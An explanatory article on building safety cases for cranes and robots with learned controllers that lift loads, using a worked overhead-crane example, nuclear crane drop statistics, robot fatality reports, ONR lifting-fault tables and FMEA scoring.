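# Safety cases for AI-controlled robots that lift and move loads

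## What a safety case is and why moving loads are dangerous

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and medical devices, and they can also write them for cranes, robot arms, mobile robots and humanoids that lift or move heavy things. A crane that is safe over a fenced floor may not be safe over a walkway, so a safety case for the first setting does not show that the crane is safe in the second. A case's operating envelope is the range of loads, places, speeds and conditions for which the case holds.

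The older alternative to a safety case is a list of design rules. A maker who follows them may presume that the machine is safe. This works well for machines that resemble earlier ones. When something about the machine is new, such as software that has learned from data how to lift, the maker has to rely more on the safety case's argument.

### Who writes it and who judges it

The nuclear industry has some of the most developed guidance on safety cases. In June 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, published *Safety cases* for its inspectors. Under this guidance, the "dutyholder", the organisation with the legal duty to keep people safe, owns the safety case. Consultants may draft the text, but the dutyholder remains responsible for it, and the people who operate and maintain the plant should help to write it. Independent reviewers then challenge the argument,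 and the regulator may assess it too. ONR also expects dutyholders to say where they have used artificial intelligence in drafting or analysis.

European law requires manufacturers of factory machinery to assess the risks of their machines, according to *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide to machine controls from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV).

A safety case can be long and expensive and still fail. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and 14 service personnel died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, criticised safety cases written to show that an aircraft was safe rather than to find out why it might not be. According to ONR, operators at one air base did not know that the Nimrod safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at the contractor, gave full access to it. The owner of a system nearly always wants it to be found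 safe, so a reviewer is most useful when looking for reasons to doubt that it is.

### The example machine

An invented example with numbers makes the steps of such an argument easier to follow. The example is an overhead crane rated at 300 kg. Its 40 kg gripper hangs on hoist ropes and carries metal castings of 200 kg each, 2 m above the floor, 50,000 times a year. Learned software chooses how to grip and move the castings. People sometimes enter the area.

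With a casting in the gripper, the ropes hold 240 kg, which is 60 kg below the rating. The number of lifts per year matters as much as the weight, because a mishap with a one-in-50,000 chance per lift would happen here about once a year.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

ONR expects a reader to be able to trace a safety case from its claims, through its arguments, to its evidence. Claims are assertions, such as "the hoist stops when the load is too heavy". Arguments are the reasoning that supports a claim, including its assumptions and limits. Evidence is the facts the arguments rely on: calculations, test results and operating records. A large claim usually rests on smaller ones, and only the smallest rest directly on evidence.

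Many engineers draw this trail as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). A claim appears as a "goal" in a rectangle, and a reference to evidence as a "solution" in a circle. A parallelogram holds the "strategy", which explains how the smaller goals together support the larger one. Ovals hold assumptions and justifications, and another symbol holds context. Solid arrowheads link a goal to its support, and hollow ones link it to its context. No chain of support may loop back on itself.

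Here is a small goal structure for the example machine, with the shapes left out:

- Goal 1: The hoist never raises a load heavier than 300 kg off the floor.
  - Strategy: Argue from the reading of the load sensor and the response of the hoist to that reading.
    - Goal 2: The sensor never reads more than 10 kg below the true load.
      - Solution: Calibration records.
    - Goal 3: The hoist stops before the load leaves the floor whenever the reading passes 290 kg.
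      - Assumption: Nobody has changed the 290 kg setting since the tests.
      - Solution: Report of stop tests with known weights.

The arithmetic holds, because a load above 300 kg must produce a reading above 290 kg, and the hoist stops at that reading. Setting the argument out like this also makes its gaps easier to find. A casting that catches on a fixed beam halfway up can pull on the ropes with far more force than its own weight, and Goal 1 does not cover that. Last month's calibration records also do not prove that the sensor works today. The SCSC says plainly that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. Tim Kelly, who did much to develop the notation, warned that people can be dazzled by a large coloured diagram and mistake its size for quality.

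### Hazards, barriers and failure rates

A hazard is a state of the machine and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a load held over a person, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. DGUV splits the likelihood into how long people are exposed to the hazard, the chance of a dangerous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once it begins.

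A barrier is a measure, such as a fence or a brake, that stops a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm. A barrier is independent if it works whatever the learned controller does. The specific action that a barrier must perform is its safety function. A useful description of a safety function states both the action and how reliably the barrier must perform it. In an overview of its safety standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, with a stated reliability. For a crane, the action might be to stop the hoist within a set time when the load passes a set limit.

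A verified precondition is a condition that a check of known reliability must confirm before the machine may move. A safe state is one the machine can remain in without causing harm, such as when its load is resting on the ground.

The British test for whether risk has been reduced enough is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner must keep adding safety measures until the next one would take money, time or trouble grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk. ALARP sets no fixed number, so the owner must show which further measures were available and why each one was not worth taking.

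Two standards set fixed numbers for the reliability of individual safety functions. IEC 61508 defines the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4. ISO 13849-1, which covers machine controls, defines the performance level (PL), which runs from a to e. SIL 4 and PL e are the most reliable levels.

SIL has two sets of bands. One set, for functions called on no more than once a year, uses the average chance that the function fails when called on (listed in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6*, 2024). The other, for functions used more often or continuously, uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour. PL uses only the hourly measure. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 renamed this measure from a "probability" to an "average frequency", with no technical change.

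| SIL | Chance of failure when called on | Dangerous failures per hour | PL in the same hourly range |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b (3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵) and c (10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶) |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none |

Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one. A PL d function in continuous use would fail dangerously about once in 114 to 1,140 years. DGUV explains that machine builders do not use SIL 4 because the machinery standards assume that machinery does not pose risks that high.

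IEC illustrates the SIL calculation with a plant where, without protection, one person would die about every 10 years. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens that interval to about 800 years. A factor between 10 and 100 corresponds to SIL 1. For PL, DGUV describes a decision tree based on whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could still get out of the way. Under the example machine, an injury could be fatal and there would be almost no time to step aside, which raises the required level towards the upper end.

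The failure rates in these bands describe only hardware that breaks at random. Other failures are systematic, meaning that somebody specified the wrong limit or the software contains an error, and the fault comes back whenever the same conditions do. For example, a perfectly reliable hoist brake gives no protection if somebody has set it to act at the wrong load. The IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which found that the specification was the primary cause in 44% of cases and that more than 60% of the failures were present before the system entered service. Both standards therefore require careful design and checking as well as an acceptable failure rate.

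### What a load can do

A raised load stores energy, and the amount is E = mgh: the mass m in kilograms, times the acceleration of gravity g (9.81 m/s²), times the height h in metres. The result is in joules (J). If the ropes of the example machine fail at 2 m, casting and gripper fall together:

240 × 9.81 × 2 ≈ 4,700 J

The same 240 kg falling from 0.3 m hits the ground with about 700 J. If the gripper opens but stays on its ropes, only the casting falls, and from 2 m it hits the ground with about 3,900 J.

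The fall from 2 m takes 0.64 seconds and ends at 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h. The force of the impact depends on how far the thing underneath gives way. If it yields by 5 cm, the average force on it is about 41 times the weight of the load. After a fall from 0.3 m, the force is still about seven times the weight, so 700 J can harm a person underneath. A steel frame can catch the load much more easily from that height, though. Lowering the carrying height removes 85% of the energy and may cost very little. An owner who argues that the risk is ALARP would need a good reason for carrying castings at 2 m, such as having to clear equipment on the floor.

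A moving load has kinetic energy ½mv², where v is its speed in metres per second. The 240 kg load has 120 J at 1 m/s and 480 J at 2 m/s, since doubling the speed quadruples the energy. Both figures are far below 4,700 J, but kinetic energy is a misleading measure of the danger of crushing. When a load pins someone against a wall, the motor keeps pushing after contact, with the mass of the moving crane behind the load, so the injury depends on the force and how long it lasts. Low speed gives a person time to move away, but it does not by itself limit how hard the motor can push.

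Loads on ropes also swing. If a crane travelling at 1 m/s with 4 m of rope out stops abruptly, the load carries on for about 0.64 m past the stopping point, far enough to hit a person standing half a metre beyond it. The load then swings back and repeats this motion about every four seconds until it dies away.

Tipping is mainly a problem for machines that stand on the floor. A 300 kg mobile robot whose centre of mass lies 0.3 m behind its front wheels is on the point of tipping when it holds 100 kg at 0.9 m in front of those wheels (300 × 0.3 = 100 × 0.9). A slightly longer reach or a hard stop will then topple it. The example machine avoids this because it runs on overhead rails, but a casting it sets down on a narrow edge can still fall over.

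Cutting the power makes many machines harmless, but a raised load can still fall because its energy comes from its height. DGUV therefore calls for extra measures on vertical axes, such as a supplementary mechanical brake.

### What changes when the controller has learned

A learned controller is software trained on data, rather than programmed with written rules, to choose grips or movements. Its maker may train only some of its parts. The perception part uses camera images to estimate where a casting lies and which way up it is. Another part chooses where the gripper closes, and another sets the path and speed of the movement. The task planning part decides which casting to move next and where to put it. Some makers instead train a single network to go from images to motor commands.

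The risk depends partly on which parts of the robot are learned. A planner that picks the wrong casting may only waste time, unless the new route passes over people, whereas a poor choice of grip can drop a 200 kg load.

A fixed program for the same job might hold a table with twelve types of casting and one grip position for each, and refuse anything else. An inspector can read the twelve rows, try each one on the real machine and know every grip that the program can command. Large conventional programs are harder to check and also contain errors, but people wrote their rules, and an inspector can read them. A learned controller has no such table. Even a modest camera image has some 300,000 pixels, so nobody can list the possible inputs, and the numbers inside a trained network do not correspond to rules that an inspector could check one by one.

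The main difficulty is that a good grip on one casting does not guarantee a good grip on the next, which may have a little more rust or lie in different light. Randomness is a smaller problem, because once training has stopped, a network will often give the same output for the same image every time. Such mistakes are systematic in the terms of the safety standards, and failure rates calculated from the wear of relays and valves do not describe them. Tests can still provide evidence about them, but how much depends on how many lifts the tests cover and how closely those lifts resemble real use.

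*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. The evidence expected for an autonomous robot included tests showing that the AI and the safety systems are independent of each other. The load-limit argument for the example machine is independent of the AI in this way as long as the learned software cannot alter the sensor reading, the 290 kg setting or the stop command. None of the argument's goals mentions the grip, so retraining the software that chooses the grip would not invalidate it.

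## How loads are dropped, and two ways to argue that a lift is safe

A load limit doesn't stop a gripper from dropping a 200 kg casting that is well within the crane's rating. Arguing that such a lift is safe requires knowing how often loads are dropped and why. Accident records often leave out successful lifts, so they can't be used to calculate a drop rate. The US nuclear industry has figures for both drops and successful lifts, at least for its heaviest loads.

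### Three drops in 54,000 lifts

In 1999, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised the concern that power stations might be doing too little about dropped loads. The commission then reviewed crane reports and found 430 problems between 1968 and 2002. It published the results in *A Survey of Crane Operating Experience at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2003).

For the drop rate, NRC considered only loads of about 27 tonnes or more, lifted from 1980 to 2002 at plants with an operating licence. It counted three drops in an estimated 54,000 lifts, or 5.6 per 100,000.

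Both numbers are uncertain. NRC staff visited nine sites and estimated about 7,600 very heavy lifts there, partly from crane records and partly from the typical number of lifts during a shutdown. They then scaled this up to the whole industry according to plant design and number of refuellings. Even with an exact lift count, three drops are so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 per 100,000 lifts (95% confidence interval).

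The first of the three accidents happened at the Byron plant in 1997. A mobile crane was lifting a 26-tonne section of runway when the load slipped about 4.6 m and stopped abruptly. The jolt broke the nylon straps, and the section fell 18 m. In May 2001, at San Onofre, an overhead crane was lowering a 34-tonne mobile crane when its Kevlar slings failed because the padding between the slings and the load was inadequate. The mobile crane fell 12 m and was severely damaged. A month later, at Turkey Point, another 34-tonne mobile crane fell when a Kevlar sling failed at a sharp corner that had not been padded properly. It fell only 20 cm, and inspectors found no damage.

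All three drops came from the rigging, meaning the slings, straps and fittings that join a load to the hook. NRC attributed them to human error, not crane defects. It concluded that duplicating the crane's load-bearing parts would not, by itself, have prevented any of them.

Luck played some part in that result. At Comanche Peak in 1999, a hoist gearbox failed while the hoist was raising a 38-tonne pump motor. The motor fell between 4.6 and 6.1 m before a link of the hoist chain happened to jam, stopping it about 2.4 m above the pump. The NRC classed this as a slip. If the link had not jammed, there would have been four drops, including one caused by the lifting machinery.

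Human error also accounts for most of the wider record. NRC attributed 73% of all crane reports, and 56% of those about very heavy loads, to poor human performance. Both figures are shares of reports rather than of drops, and many of the reports concern a skipped test or a breach of procedure. About half of the 430 problems had no effect on equipment or people.

For loads of all weights, the NRC found 57 drops but could not calculate a rate because nobody knows how many lifts the plants made. The count rose from 15 in 1981–1992 to 24 in 1993–2002, even though the later period was two years shorter and the average number of operating reactors had grown by only 9%.

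### An older estimate and its guesses

An earlier NRC report, *Control of Heavy Loads at Nuclear Power Plants* (George, 1980), gave an expected range of 1 to 15 lifting-system failures per 100,000 lifts. The 2003 figure falls well inside that range, but the agreement doesn't confirm the figure because of where the range came from.

George's team used accident data from the US Navy, which had no exact count of its cranes or lifts. Navy staff believed that 2,500 to 3,000 cranes and hoists were in active use. A few made five or ten lifts a year and others four or five a day, so the team settled on an average of 100 to 500 lifts per crane per year, or 250,000 to 1.5 million lifts a year in total.

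For the drops, the team took the 31 drops and "potential" drops that the Navy had recorded in the first ten months of 1977, equivalent to 37 a year. It doubled this to 74 for the upper limit, in case only half of the events had reached the database. The two extremes are then:

37 ÷ 1,500,000 ≈ 2.5 per 100,000 lifts

74 ÷ 250,000 ≈ 30 per 100,000 lifts

Finally, the team halved both figures because it expected nuclear plants to train their operators and inspect their cranes better than the Navy did, although nobody had measured that improvement.

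The lift count is the weakest part because its upper limit is six times its lower limit and it depends on what a few experienced people believed. A range as wide as 1 to 15 would have agreed with almost any plausible result, so the match with the 2003 figure is weak support for either estimate.

In a draft *Assessment of Heavy Loads*, NRC staff examined newer Navy data on crane accidents from 1996 to mid-1999. Drops made up 9% of the accidents, with 6% due to rigging and 3% to the crane and its operation. Like the earlier data, the newer data did not include a count of lifts. They contained about twice as many incidents over the same length of time, so the staff assumed that the number of lifts had also doubled and kept the old rate.

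The same draft suggests that a drop rate calculated from a list of parts may be misleading. It combined the failure rates of components and people in a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures lead to a larger one. It concluded that hardware failures dominated and that operating and rigging errors contributed only about a quarter of the total. But a few years later, NRC looked at three real drops of very heavy loads, and all of them involved human error. The comparison is not quite fair, since the draft concerned casks of spent fuel on cranes with duplicated parts. Still, it is much easier to estimate how often a brake will fail than how often someone will choose the wrong padding for a sling.

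### What takes the place of rigging

On a robot, the gripper replaces the slings, and the choice of grip replaces the rigger's judgement about where and how to attach them. If the nuclear pattern carries over, the example machine is most likely to drop a casting because of a bad grip, with its ropes, brake and gearbox all working. In that case, an owner who gathered plenty of evidence about the crane but very little about the gripper would have little evidence about the most likely cause of a drop.

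Rigging accounts for a smaller share of accidents in other records. George also reported that poor rigging or slings accounted for 34% of more than 1,000 crane accidents known to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In the Navy data from the 1970s, rigging caused 7% of the drops and potential drops, and crane operators caused 70%. In half of those operator errors, somebody had left a hoist running upwards or had raised it to its limit by mistake. On the example machine, learned software chooses the movement as well as the grip, so it can make the operator's errors as well as the rigger's.

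The two kinds of error also interact, as they did at Byron, where an abrupt stop broke the straps. Suppose the example machine is lowering a casting at 1 m/s and stops within 0.1 seconds. The deceleration is 10 m/s², and the gripper has to hold

200 × (9.81 + 10) ≈ 4,000 N

which is twice the casting's weight of about 2,000 N. A grip that could hold one and a half times the weight would be perfectly good at rest and would fail during that stop. Testing the grips on a slow, smooth crane would not reveal the problem.

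In the nuclear record, the grapples that grip fuel assemblies are a closer comparison to robot grippers than slings are. More than half of the 57 drops happened with cranes over spent fuel pools, and NRC attributed these largely to human error or the operation of the grapple. At Vermont Yankee in 1993, nobody checked that the grapple had engaged properly, and an assembly came loose and fell back into the reactor core. At Nine Mile Point in the same year, an operator moved the crane believing that the grapple had released its load, when it had not. Unfortunately, nobody counted how many of these lifts were made.

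A robot's drop rate is likely to differ from the nuclear one, but it could be higher or lower. It could be higher because each lift gets less preparation. A crew preparing to lift 34 tonnes has time to walk around the load and look at the slings, and NRC thought that the extra attention, briefings and training might explain the smaller share of human error with very heavy loads. The example machine's 50,000 castings would not each get a briefing. The rate could be lower because the machine handles similar objects with the same gripper all year, whereas a nuclear plant makes about 25 very heavy lifts per reactor per year, with loads ranging from pump motors to other cranes.

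The largest difference is probably in how the errors are distributed. Riggers make different mistakes on different days, whereas a learned controller that misjudges one rusty casting will tend to misjudge them all. Suppose 1,000 of the year's 50,000 castings come from a rusty batch and 1% of those slip. There would be ten drops, perhaps within a single week, even if the controller dropped none of the other 49,000. The yearly average would be 20 drops per 100,000 lifts, although the rate was 1,000 per 100,000 for the rusty batch and zero for the rest.

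### Injuries from robots

Robot injury statistics count injuries rather than dropped loads. They leave out a box dropped onto an empty floor, because no one is hurt, and they don't include the number of boxes moved.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 injuries to operators in robot-related tasks in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. Manufacturing, where most industrial robots work, accounted for 355 of them. An analysis of OSHA data cited in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* found that pinching and pinning are among the most frequent ways stationary robots cause severe injuries in the United States. Many of the victims injured or lost fingers.

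Even deaths are hard to count. A search for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* returns records of a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024 and of someone who died of natural causes.

The death that attracted the most attention happened in November 2023, when a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets killed a man at a plant in South Korea. He worked for a robotics company and was inspecting the robot's sensor. According to a Yonhap news agency report in The Korea Times, *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes.

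Police gave a different emphasis the next day, saying that early evidence pointed to human error rather than a problem with the machine, Kim reported for the Associated Press in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. They were still investigating whether the robot was defective or badly designed. *Robot crushes worker to death*, a longer version of the report in SunStar, adds that the robot's arms grabbed the man and pressed him against a conveyor belt.

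The claim that a robot mistook a man for a box therefore comes from a first-day report that hedged it with "apparently". Human error and poor detection could also both have contributed. A robot that closes its arms on whatever arrives at a certain spot can grab a man without misidentifying him. If the robot did mistake him for a box, better recognition software might have saved him. The police account makes it more natural to ask why he was within reach of a robot that could still move.

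Several other deaths raise that question too:

- In Britain in 2017, a robotic packing arm crushed Andrew Tibbott, who was trying to clean a sensor. According to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), in *Company owner jailed and firm fined £700,000 after death of employee*, the line's safety fencing and automatic shut-off were among the protections that people had deliberately disabled or bypassed two years earlier.
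- In Japan in June 2025, an agency worker leaned in between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment, and the robot trapped the worker against the jig. The worker died the following January, according to the Shizuoka Labour Bureau's list of fatal accidents (*死亡災害発生状況*).
- In the United States in 2015, the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on a warehouse worker. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) notes that torn plastic wrapping often obstructed the vehicles' sensors.

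Only the forklift death involved something falling or descending from a height. These cases are too few to show how common each kind of accident is, but they are relevant to any safety case that depends on keeping people away. Two of these workers were attending to a sensor and a third was checking the equipment. People go near a robot when something about it needs attention, which may also be when the robot is least predictable.

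### Two strategies

In *Nuclear lifting operations and lifting equipment* (2025), ONR tells its inspectors that safety cases for nuclear lifts generally follow one of two strategies. In a limited-consequence case, the owner accepts that the load might fall and argues that the fall would not cause unacceptable harm. In a low-probability case, the owner accepts that a fall could be disastrous and argues that it is very unlikely. Before choosing either strategy, the owner should ask whether the lift is necessary. George had offered American plants much the same choice between the two strategies in 1980.

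ONR gives two examples. A flask of nuclear material may be strong enough to survive a fall with its shielding intact. The main claim is then about the flask, and a crane built to ordinary industrial standards may be good enough. But if a lifting system could fail onto a reactor pressure vessel, the consequences might be unacceptable whatever the load is made of, so the main claim has to be about the crane.

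#### Limiting the consequences

For a nuclear site, a limited-consequence case must show that a dropped load would not release an unacceptable amount of nuclear material, stop the removal of heat, or start an accidental chain reaction. Even if the case shows this, the owner must still take all reasonably practicable steps to prevent a drop.

Such a case often depends on how high the load is lifted. A hoist can keep pulling until the hook block hits the underside of the crane and the rope snaps. ONR therefore expects an owner who claims limited consequences to show that the load physically cannot be raised above the height from which a fall is tolerable, not just that there is an instruction to keep it low.

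The two accidents of 2001 show how much height can matter. In both, a similar rigging error caused Kevlar slings to fail, and the 34-tonne mobile crane they were lifting fell. The 12 m fall at San Onofre released about 4 million joules and damaged the crane. The 20 cm fall at Turkey Point released about 67,000 joules, a sixtieth as much, and left the crane undamaged.

ONR considers this strategy potentially more robust because it gives protection even after the lifting system has failed. The argument also does not depend on the cause of the fall, since a worn gripper, a rigger's mistake and an error in learned software can all lead to the same impact. The owner of a machine with a learned controller therefore does not have to predict everything the software might do, which is a great advantage. That advantage disappears if the software controls how high the load is carried or where it goes,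 and nothing else limits either.

This case can still be hard to make. Lifts often happen near other important equipment, and the owner has to consider what a falling or swinging load would do to all of it. The crane may also collapse, and its structure can release far more energy than its load. In the US, only eight of 74 nuclear facilities told NRC that they had analysed the consequences of dropping heavy loads. In the calculations that NRC collected, the predicted consequences of very similar accidents varied greatly.

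Engineers can build a flask to survive a fall, but they cannot do the same for a person standing under a casting in a factory. When people are at risk, a limited-consequence case has to rely on keeping them out from under the load or on making the impact mild enough. If neither is possible, the owner needs a low-probability case. For example, a worker may have to guide a heavy part into place by hand, and a robot that lifts patients cannot keep people away from its load.

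#### Making a drop unlikely

A low-probability case has to cover everything that holds the load up, for the whole life of the machine. ONR calls this "a significant challenge" and tells its inspectors to examine such cases in greater detail. Operating experience can help, but failure rates for lifting equipment are often hard to establish because cranes and their uses vary widely and many failures involve operator error. Any data used should be relevant to the particular lifting system and the way people use it, so the nuclear drop rate would be poor evidence for a robot.

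A device that guards against one fault may create another, and stronger parts are often heavier, so they do more damage if they fall. A robot's grip helps hold the load up, so an owner who argues that a drop is very unlikely has to show that the learned controller chooses good grips, which is difficult to test.

#### Using both

The two strategies can support each other. Sellafield Ltd, which runs a large British nuclear site, designed a standard crane for up to 30 future installations. Its main strategy, according to ONR's *Sellafield Limited Approach to Applying Crane Category Management* (2021), is to keep the load attached, secure and under control. For hazardous materials, it also uses packages and structures that can withstand an impact.

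ONR was broadly satisfied with Sellafield's analysis of nuclear faults, but found that the company had not yet shown that the design took adequate account of conventional health and safety. ONR later inspected the site after two failures of manual lifting equipment. It concluded that the risk assessments had missed important dangers to workers, including the high probability that a load would snag and then possibly drop (*Sellafield*, December 2023). The sample of equipment that the nuclear safety case relied on was adequate. So a site can have a sound case for its nuclear lifts and still overlook the workers near its other lifts. A factory safety case that borrows these strategies has to protect workers from dropped loads as the nuclear guidance protects the reactor.

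### What this means for the example machine

At the nuclear rate, the example machine would drop

50,000 × 5.6 ÷ 100,000 = 2.8 castings a year

The crane makes almost as many lifts in one year as the US nuclear industry made with very heavy loads in 23 years. At the same drop rate per lift, each reactor would have one drop in about 700 years, while this crane would have one about every four months.

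The figure is only illustrative. It comes from three accidents involving slings and loads over a hundred times heavier than a casting. With so few events, the estimate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8 drops a year. That range does not account for the differences between riggers and software, so the real machine's drop rate could be much lower or much higher.

Suppose the owner wanted a low-probability case with no more than one drop in 100 years. That is one drop in 5 million lifts, a rate 280 times lower than the nuclear rate. When no failures have occurred, the draft NRC assessment puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of trials. To support one drop in 5 million lifts from trials alone, the owner would need 15 million lifts without a drop, which would take the example machine 300 years.

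Changing the lift is more promising. If the machine carries castings at 0.3 m, a fall has far less energy and nobody can stand underneath. A casting could still crush a foot, so the consequences would be less severe but still unacceptable. A casting carried that low could also hit someone's legs, which makes speed and stopping more important. By ONR's standard, a height that the software has only learned to prefer does not count, so the owner would need a physical limit on height.

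The route can also change the odds of serious damage. George recommended fixed paths that avoid vulnerable equipment and follow the floor's beams where practical, with mechanical stops or electrical interlocks to keep loads away from spent fuel. By that report's estimates, a heavy load could cause serious damage along only 0.5% to 6.25% of its path. The same reasoning applies to routing loads away from people in a factory.

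Some invented numbers make the effect visible. Suppose that someone is in the area during 5% of the lifts, and that a load which falls while someone is there has a 10% chance of hitting that person. A better route might reduce the 10% to 1%. A gate that stays locked until the casting is on the ground, and fails once in 100 attempts to enter, would reduce the 5% to 0.05%. With 2.8 drops a year, the results are:

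| Arrangement | Lifts with someone in the area | Chance that a falling load hits them | Average time between people hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 5% | 10% | 70 years |
| Better route | 5% | 1% | 700 years |
| Locked gate | 0.05% | 10% | 7,000 years |
| Both | 0.05% | 1% | 70,000 years |

The machine drops just as many castings in the last row as in the first, and the learned controller has not improved. The owner's argument for safety now depends on the route and the gate instead of the software, and these are much easier to test.

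Multiplying the factors is valid only if they are independent, and the robot deaths give reason to doubt that they are. If the gripper starts to slip, someone will want to go in and look at it, perhaps by bypassing the gate. That person is then near the load when a drop is most likely. George faced a similar problem with crane operators, because someone who ignores the prescribed route may also be more likely to mishandle the load. The team therefore assumed that a lifting failure was ten times as likely once the operator had left the route and the interlocks had failed. The same factor would cut the 70,000 years in the last row to 7,000, and a gate that people routinely bypass would bring the figure back to 700 years or less.

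## Finding the hazards of a machine that chooses how to lift

The route and the gate guard only against a casting falling on somebody. Before claiming that the whole machine is safe, its owner needs a list of the other things that could go wrong, including some that have never happened. Much of that list already exists for ordinary cranes.

### Twelve lifting faults

An appendix to ONR's lifting guide describes twelve faults, most of them illustrated with an overhead crane. The right-hand column below applies them to the example machine.

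| Fault | What happens | How learned software could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Double blocking | The hook block or load rises into the underside of the crane | It keeps commanding "lift" for too long |
| Overload | The load is heavier than the rating | It picks up two castings that have stuck together |
| Restrained load | Something still holds the load down | It lifts a casting that is still clamped to its stand |
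| Snagging | A rising load catches under an obstruction | It starts the lift partly under a beam |
| Uncontrolled lowering | The load comes down too fast or falls freely | It commands too fast a descent, although a broken brake or gearbox is a likelier cause |
| Ledged load | A descending load lands on an obstruction | It misjudges where a rack ends |
| Load collision | A travelling load hits something | It chooses a path too close to a pillar |
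| High wind | Wind pushes on the crane or load | None (the crane is indoors) |
| Earthquake | Shaking adds to the forces on the crane | None |
| Derailment | The crane runs past the end of its track or loses a wheel | It drives towards the end of the rails at full speed |
| Crane-to-crane collision | Two cranes or their loads meet | It enters the area of a second crane, if there is one |
| Mobile crane collapse | A mobile crane topples or buckles | None (the crane runs on fixed rails) |

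The ledged load is probably the least familiar of these. Suppose the example machine lowers a casting and one end lands on a rack. The rack now carries 80 kg of the 240 kg, and the ropes carry the other 160 kg. Because the ropes are still taut, a slack-rope detector will not trip, which is why ONR warns that such detectors may not be suitable for this fault. If the software treats the interrupted descent as arrival at the floor, it will open the gripper and the casting will tip off the rack. If the hoist keeps lowering instead, the ropes will go slack. The casting may then slide off the rack and drop until the ropes stop it with a jerk, much like the one that broke the straps at Byron.

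When a load is restrained or snagged, ONR warns, electrical overload protection may react too slowly to prevent a major overload.

For each fault, ONR sets out what should be in place under six headings. When the fault is a ledged load, planning means removing ledges or leaving more clearance. Indication and warning covers anything that shows whether the hook is in the right position, such as a laser and a target on the floor. Protection and mitigation covers devices that act on the fault, such as a tilt detector. The operator's instructions are to let the load stop swinging first, watch it from the best available position and keep other people out. Recovery to safety starts with clearing the area and looking for damage before anyone sets the load down. The last heading is reporting the incident.

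Recovery after a stop is easy to neglect, but a crane that has stopped with a casting balanced on a rack is not in a safe state. A human operator can look at the rack and work out what to do. Without an operator, somebody has to plan the recovery beforehand or go and stand near the load to work it out.

ONR says that its tables are not a definitive list and that interactions with other equipment may cause further faults. None of the twelve entries describes a working gripper that closes in the wrong place, which is an important gap for robots. The nearest is uncontrolled lowering, which ONR defines as the result of a mechanical, electrical or control failure. All three of the very heavy nuclear drops resulted from how people had attached the load, so an owner who considered only these twelve faults could miss the most likely cause of a dropped casting.

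### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers have several methods for extending such a list. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts of a machine. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe five steps:

1. Divide the machine into components.
2. Write down what each component is for.
3. List the ways in which each could fail, with the causes and effects.
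4. Score each failure.
5. Choose measures to prevent the failure or reduce its effects.

The score is called the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

With ratings from 1 to 5, it runs from 1 to 125. The detection rating has to run backwards, so that a failure nobody would notice gets a 5. (Sulaman and colleagues print this scale the other way round, which would give priority to the failures that are easiest to notice.)

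Here are some invented entries for the command "lift" on the example machine:

| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoist brake | Slips when the motor stops | The casting sinks or falls | 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Load sensor | Reading sticks at 240 kg | The hoist lifts an overload | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Gripper finger | Cracks | The casting falls | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
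| Camera | Loosens and points slightly to one side | The gripper closes near an edge | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 |

The method is good at making people go through every part, even dull ones such as camera brackets. It is awkward to apply to the network that chooses the grip. "Chooses a point too near the edge" is a valid entry, with a severity of 5, but its occurrence rating is hard to fill in because it depends on how many rusty castings the foundry delivers next month.

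Colin Chambers, of the science division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), filled in such entries for a small driverless vehicle that carries parts around a factory, using what appear to be ten-point ratings (*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, 2025). A vision system that misreads its surroundings scored 9 × 5 × 7 = 315, the highest of the four entries shown. A deliberate attack on the sensors scored 10 × 2 × 8 = 160, the lowest, despite having the worst possible severity. Because the ratings are multiplied, a low guess about frequency can push a potentially fatal failure to the bottom of the list. An owner would do better to look at every entry with a high severity, whatever its total.

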